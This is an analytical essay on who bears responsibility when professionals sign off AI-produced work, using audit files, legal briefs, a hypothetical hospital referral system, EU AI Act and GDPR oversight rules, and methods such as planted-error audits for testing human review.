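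Auditing comes closest to requiring signers to show why their work is right. Under International Standard on Auditing 230, an audit file must enable "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the audit" to understand what the auditors did, what evidence they obtained, and how they reached their main conclusions. The US standard is nearly the same. An auditor can use a spoken explanation to clarify the file but not to replace it.

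Suppose an AI system reads a company's 400 leases and adds up what the company owes. To let an outsider follow the work, the auditor could keep a file with the leases, the version of the system and its instructions, the payment it found in each lease with a page number, and a record of the auditor's own check of a random sample of those payments against the leases. The outsider could then repeat any part of the check without knowing how the model works inside. A note that the system had confirmed the total would not allow this.

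The auditor would also have to address possible errors in the unsampled leases in the file. If the auditor compares 60 leases and finds no errors, up to about 18 of the 400 could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. An experienced outsider would expect the auditor to have considered whether that is acceptable, given the size of the leases.

This rule worked partly because an audit procedure took effort to write up and was hard to describe convincingly without having carried it out. An AI system can now write the description as easily as it does the work. The page numbers and the sample are therefore more useful than the prose around them, because an outsider can check them against the leases.

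The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published guidance on AI in audits in June 2025. Its accompanying review found that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality. A firm that doesn't monitor this has little evidence of a tool's reliability to put in its files.

The best-known failure at a large accounting firm involved a consulting report, not an audit. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm charged the government about A$440,000 to review a computer system that applies penalties to people on welfare. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte refunded part of the fee and issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model.

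The government department said that the report's recommendations had not changed. The recommendations may well have been right, as the lawyer's side was in *Leiske*, but the client had paid for recommendations backed by evidence. Rudge could find the errors by looking up the references, without repeating the review. *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself* (Germer, 2026), an opinion article for accountants, treats recent failures of this kind at large firms as a warning about AI in auditing. A KPMG report about AI later had similar problems, according to *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, 2026).

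### When checking costs more than the AI saves

This checking takes time, and Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that the more efficient AI makes a lawyer's work, the greater the need to verify its output by hand, so AI's net value to lawyers is often negligible. The argument is based on lawyers' duties, which stay the same when a draft takes less time to produce. Yuvaraj calls the argument a hypothesis in an article for the University of Auckland, and Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that it is not based on new empirical evidence.

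Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people at small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria in 2023 for *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*. The important work was making a draft defensible enough to send to a client, which included finding usable sources when the AI's references failed. Drafting was rarely the hard part. *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that accountants spend part of the time AI saves them on checking its work. Neither source shows that checking uses up all the time saved.

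A simple calculation shows when it would. Let H be the hours a task takes by hand, G the hours it takes with AI, and V the hours spent verifying the result. If an error remains with probability p and would cost L hours, the expected saving is

H − G − V − pL.

Suppose a brief takes a lawyer ten hours by hand and one hour with AI. Verifying the AI's draft takes another six hours and leaves a 2% chance of an error that would lose the lawyer 200 hours, which is an expected loss of four hours. Using AI therefore takes 11 hours on average, one more than writing the brief by hand. The lawyer would break even if verification took five hours, or if the chance of a remaining error were 1.5%.

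The lawyer could also reduce the chance of an error by checking for longer. Lijo's model of a reviewer searching for an error gives the best amount of checking. Suppose the draft has a 40% chance of containing a serious error, and finding it takes two hours on average. Six hours of checking then leaves about a 2% chance that a serious error remains, as in the example. The table compares six hours with the best amount of checking under three sets of assumptions, ignoring the time needed to repair errors.

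| | Hours of checking | Chance of a remaining error | Expected saving in hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original example | 6 | 2% | −1.0 |
| The same draft, with the best amount of checking | 7.4 | 1% | −0.4 |
| An AI that makes a quarter as many errors | 4.6 | 1% | 2.4 |
| Errors that take a quarter as long to find | 2.5 | 0.25% | 6.0 |

No amount of checking makes AI worthwhile for the original draft. Making errors four times quicker to find helps much more than making them four times rarer, because it shortens the search and leaves fewer errors at the end. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a law firm choosing between two AI tools should consider how easily its lawyers can check the output as well as how often it is wrong.

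The calculation also assumes that work done without AI has no errors. If a brief written without AI had a 1% chance of an error that caused a 200-hour loss, using AI would save an hour in the original example instead of losing one. A partner who signs a junior lawyer's brief also has to review it whether or not AI was used. If that review would take four hours, using AI adds only two of the six hours of verification, and the result improves by four hours. Yuvaraj's argument is strongest for lawyers who know the subject well and would otherwise write the brief themselves.

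The argument fails when checking takes much less effort than drafting. An AI system might spend hours searching 10,000 emails for proof that a company knew about a defect, and the lawyer could confirm the result by reading the one email it found. But if the system finds nothing, the lawyer has no similarly quick way to confirm that. The argument is also weak when a mistake would do little harm. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) contrasts the light checking needed for low-stakes tasks with the heavy checking needed for core legal work.

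*Closing the Loop (2026)* proposes making more legal work easy to check by translating legal rules and claims into a formal language. An AI system would suggest arguments, and a program would reject any that did not follow from the rules, much as Lean does for proofs. This could work well for calculating a filing deadline. It would be much harder for a rule that depends on whether someone acted reasonably, because a lawyer would first have to decide what "reasonably" means in the case and then check that the formal version matched that meaning.

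Fines alone give lawyers little reason to do as much checking as their duties require. In the original example, six hours of checking would take $1,800 worth of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. It would reduce the chance of an error by 38 percentage points, which would save about $950 in expected fines even if every error led to a $2,500 fine. Clients, opponents and courts bear some of the other harm from an error. The risk of suspension or of losing a client would give a lawyer much more reason to check.

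## Who should answer when the signer could not have checked the work?

The lawyers in *Leiske* and *Fletcher* could have read the decisions they cited, so it seems fair that they were held responsible for not doing so. It is harder to say who should answer for an error that the signer had no real chance of finding.

Suppose a hospital receives 300 referrals a day, and an AI system recommends an urgent or a routine appointment for each patient. The system reads the whole medical record. A clinician sees a half-page summary and the recommendation, and has two minutes to approve or change it. One patient's summary mentions tiredness and gives the latest haemoglobin level, which is just within the normal range. The full record shows that the level has fallen steadily for two years, a possible sign of bowel cancer, but that record is in a different computer system and takes about 25 minutes to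 read. The AI system recommends a routine appointment and the clinician approves it. By the time a specialist sees the patient three months later, the cancer has spread.

### Blaming the clinician, or nobody

On the simplest view, the clinician is responsible because they signed. The Federation of State Medical Boards takes roughly this position when it holds physicians ultimately responsible for their use of AI. This helps patients, who know whom to ask and don't have to work out which company or department made the mistake. But nobody in this role gets more than two minutes, so the clinician could have avoided the risk only by refusing the job. Punishing this clinician also would not protect the next patient, whose referral a colleague will approve in the same way.

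Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible for what some machines do. People normally answer for a machine if they know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that learns from experience can develop behaviour that its makers did not write and could not predict, and that its operators may be unable to control. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility do not cover them.

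In the referral case, the gap seems smaller than this suggests. Someone at the hospital decided that two minutes was enough, someone left the earlier results off the screen, and the supplier could have measured how often the system missed urgent cases. They can all answer for those decisions, even if nobody could have predicted that the system would overlook this patient's falling haemoglobin. A gap would remain if the supplier had tested the system well, the hospital had given clinicians enough time and information, and a careful clinician had still missed the error. There might then be nobody to blame, although the hospital could still explain what happened and compensate the patient.

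In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish describes a different danger, that blame falls on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the organisations behind it. One example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had switched itself off, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Unlike the clinician, who did what a better clinician would have done in the same two minutes, those pilots did make mistakes.

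### Matching responsibility to control

Lin and colleagues argue that people should bear responsibility in proportion to their ability to verify the work and intervene. If a role makes that impossible, whoever designed the role should answer for the result. The developer and the hospital must define what reviewers should do and need to know, provide a screen that makes the job possible, and disclose ways of using the system that are likely to weaken oversight. The hospital must also give reviewers enough time. Clinicians keep a duty to question recommendations and raise concerns, as far as the system and the workplace allow.

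When an institution can't guarantee the understanding that oversight requires, Lin and colleagues say it should redesign the task, change the reviewer's role, or reassign responsibility. Redesign is probably the best choice for the referral system. A graph of past haemoglobin results beside the recommendation would let a clinician see the fall in a few seconds and check a recommendation they otherwise couldn't. However, the hospital has to know in advance what kind of error to expect, because the graph wouldn't help if the system had misread a scan.

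Changing the role could mean no longer asking clinicians to approve every recommendation. Approving 300 referrals at two minutes each takes ten hours of clinicians' time a day. In the same ten hours, they could read 24 full records, choosing some because the symptoms look worrying and the rest at random. The other 276 recommendations would go through without human approval. The present arrangement may not be much safer, depending on how many errors clinicians catch in two minutes. The hospital would need to measure that before making the change.

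Reassigning responsibility means giving it to people who can act on it, such as a head of service who can change the time limit or suspend the system. In a radiology example in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, radiologists correct individual reports, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many cases, and a clinical lead can suspend the system for the conditions affected. Involving more people also carries a risk. The paper applies its framework to hiring and finds that responsibility could become diffuse between two official overseers, with each presumably leaving the job to the other.

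The patient also needs to be able to find out who is responsible. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), which discusses US government agencies, distinguishes between two things outsiders may want to know, the reasons for a decision and the official or institution responsible for it. Even if nobody could explain the recommendation, a hospital could at least name the head of service as the responsible person in the appointment letter.

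### Would signers stop checking?

One objection is that clinicians will check less if they no longer take the blame. In two minutes, a clinician can catch some errors, such as a routine recommendation for a patient whose summary mentions rapid weight loss. A clinician who expects the hospital to answer for everything might approve that recommendation without checking. Clinicians might even prefer to know less if "I could not have checked" became an accepted excuse.

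Some experimental evidence supports this worry. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people using an automated aid in a simulated flight task made fewer automation bias errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But these participants could check the aid against other instruments. The result is therefore good evidence that accountability makes people use the checks they have, but little evidence about people who have none.

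Lin and colleagues' principle fits this result fairly well, because it keeps the duty to check wherever checking is feasible. The clinician would still answer for missing the weight loss. An inquiry can stop ignorance from becoming an excuse by considering what a competent clinician with the same screen and the same two minutes would have found, much as courts do when deciding whether a doctor was negligent. A clinician who realises that the role makes checking impossible should also report this. That duty is worth little unless the hospital protects people who report, since a junior doctor may reasonably fear the consequences.

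Blame can also make care worse when people have no way to check. Clinicians who expect punishment for every missed urgent case, but can't tell which cases are urgent, can protect themselves by marking more patients as urgent. Suppose 30 of the 300 patients need an urgent appointment and the hospital has 40 such appointments a day. If clinicians mark 100 patients as urgent, including all 30, and the booking office can't tell them apart, only about 12 of the 30 will get an appointment that day. The hospital can respond to the threat of a penalty better than clinicians can, because it can pay for more time or a better screen.

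### What EU law requires, and when

EU law on AI places its main oversight duties on organisations, not individual reviewers. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something goes wrong, interpret the output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override the output and stop the system. The referral screen lets a clinician change the recommendation, but a clinician who can't see the falling haemoglobin has no reason to do so.

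*Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system, here the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention time, though "support" could reasonably include it.

The Act requires more when a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

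These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

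| Rule | What it covers | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Staff knowledge of AI | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Oversight of AI in listed uses, such as employment and credit | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Oversight of AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |

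The National Law Review lists medical devices among the regulated products, so the 2028 date probably applies to the referral system. The Commission may limit Article 14 for such products where existing product law gives equivalent protection. A system already on the market when the rules take effect will have to comply only if its design later changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities, in which case it must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Article 14 might never apply to the referral system if it went on sale in 2027, only private hospitals used it, and no later update counted as a significant change.

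Article 4 once required organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. It now requires them to take measures that support this knowledge, and states that they need not guarantee any particular level.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives the patient a stronger argument today. Article 22 restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, explains that organisations cannot avoid this rule with a token human review. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh all the relevant data. The patient could argue that a two-minute approval fails this test because the clinician never saw the relevant data. If a court agreed, the hospital's decisions would count as automated decisions based on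 health data, which the GDPR allows only in limited circumstances, such as when the patient has explicitly consented.

People affected by such automated decisions can also ask for an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer had a right to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. A company that objects on grounds of trade secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer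 may see.

The ruling requires something close to a faithful explanation, which is different from a justification. The hospital could rerun the system with different haemoglobin results and tell the patient which ones would have led to an urgent appointment. If only the latest result made a difference, the patient would learn that the system had ignored the two-year fall. The explanation would not settle the medical question of whether that fall should have led to an urgent appointment.

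The AI Act has its own right to an explanation in Article 86. This right also covers decisions in which a person took part, but only for the uses the Act lists, so it may not help a patient whose case involved a medical device. AlgoSoc, a research programme, explains that the right applies only where the GDPR gives no such right. Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions and has formally applied since August 2026, but its present effect is unclear because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet.

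### When required oversight gives false assurance

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argued that rules like these can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that they rely on people to judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes, which research suggests people mostly can't do. The promise of oversight can then make a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt. It also shifts accountability from the agencies and suppliers that chose the system to the front-line staff who use it. Similarly, a hospital board might buy a system because a clinician approves every recommendation, even if it would never buy that system to make decisions alone.

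The planted-error experiments support Green's premise that people often fail to catch errors, though some reviewers did well. It is harder to show that the promise of oversight leads organisations to adopt systems they would otherwise reject, because that requires knowing what they would have done without it. Even if the promise doesn't affect adoption, a requirement that reviewers can't meet gives patients less protection than it appears to.

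Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight, and the public could review the case. The AI Act's requirement of effective oversight could lead to something similar, but regulators would need a way to test whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough. Meanwhile, companies tend to point to an organisation chart as proof that they have assigned competent overseers, according to an article from IAPP, an association for privacy professionals.

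### How a hospital can tell whether its review works

The hospital already records 300 approvals a day, but these show only that clinicians clicked a button. To find out what the review achieves, the hospital could start with an audit in which a second clinician reads the full records of randomly chosen patients without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first clinician's decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* judges oversight by how much it reduces harm, so the audit should compare errors before and after the review.

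Suppose the hospital audits 400 referrals and finds that the AI was wrong in 16 of them, and that clinicians corrected two of these errors and added none. The clinicians' catch rate is then 12.5%, but with only 16 errors the true rate could be from about 3.5% to 36%. The audit would take about 167 hours of clinicians' time. The auditors may also be wrong, especially if the record is incomplete, so the hospital should compare their judgements with later diagnoses. An audit within the first week also lets the hospital bring forward the appointments of patients it finds in the wrong queue.

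Override rates, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, cost almost nothing to collect. On their own they are easy to misread, because clinicians will rarely override an excellent system and may also rarely override a poor one. They become more useful when the hospital knows how often the AI is wrong. If it is wrong in a proportion *e* of cases and clinicians override a proportion *o*, they can't be catching more than

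*o* / *e*

of the errors. The audit put *e* at 4%. If clinicians override 0.5% of recommendations over several months, they catch at most one error in eight. Even if the true error rate were 2.5%, near the bottom of the range that the audit allows, they would catch at most one in five. A high override rate proves much less. Clinicians who change 40 recommendations in 1,000 may have corrected 40 errors or spoiled 40 correct recommendations.

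Planted errors measure the catch rate more directly. The hospital could add invented referrals with wrong recommendations to the clinicians' normal work, and remove them before anyone books an appointment. It should also add some with correct recommendations, to measure false alarms. If clinicians correct 12 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, with a likely range of 39% to 78%. That rate applies only to errors like the planted ones, and a hospital that wants a good result can plant easy ones. Clinicians who know about the test may also check more carefully, which is good for patients, but the catch rate may fall if the tests stop.

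The same method can help decide who should answer for an error. The hospital could plant similar errors for clinicians working under normal conditions and for others who have 25 minutes and the full record.

| Result | Probable reason for the misses | Who is best placed to fix it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most clinicians catch the error in two minutes, but one repeatedly misses it | That clinician's knowledge or attention | The clinician, with the hospital's help |
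| Clinicians catch it with the full record and 25 minutes, but not in normal conditions | The time limit or the screen | The hospital |
| Clinicians miss it even with the full record and 25 minutes | The check requires something that clinicians don't know | The hospital and the supplier |

The missed cancer probably belongs in the second row. The hospital could separate the effect of the time limit from that of the screen by giving another group the haemoglobin graph but only two minutes.

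Records of time per item can show that a check did not happen. At 240 words a minute, a 250-word summary takes about a minute to read, so a clinician who approves a referral in ten seconds has not read the summary properly. A longer time is weak evidence of a check, because the clinician may have been on the phone. Averages can also mislead, since 30 approvals in an hour could mean one every two minutes or 25 in the last five minutes. If the hospital sets a minimum time, some clinicians will leave the window open until it passes.

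Written reasons are most useful after something has gone wrong, when they give the patient or an inquiry something to question. They are weaker evidence that a check took place, because a clinician can copy the summary or have an AI system write the reason. A reason that mentions a test result found only in the full record is more convincing. Lin and colleagues recommend asking for written reasons only in cases that are new, uncertain or high-stakes, so that the request doesn't become a formality.

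A hospital that runs these tests itself has an interest in passing them. To deal with a similar problem in government, Caputo suggests that agencies keep a file on each AI system's purpose, versions, evaluation and monitoring, and that courts defer to agencies that have audited their systems against set standards. If courts treated hospitals the same way, a hospital would have a good reason to find out, before a patient is harmed, what two minutes of review can catch. The standards would need to rule out tests that are too easy, because a hospital could otherwise earn the court's deference by planting errors that anyone would notice.
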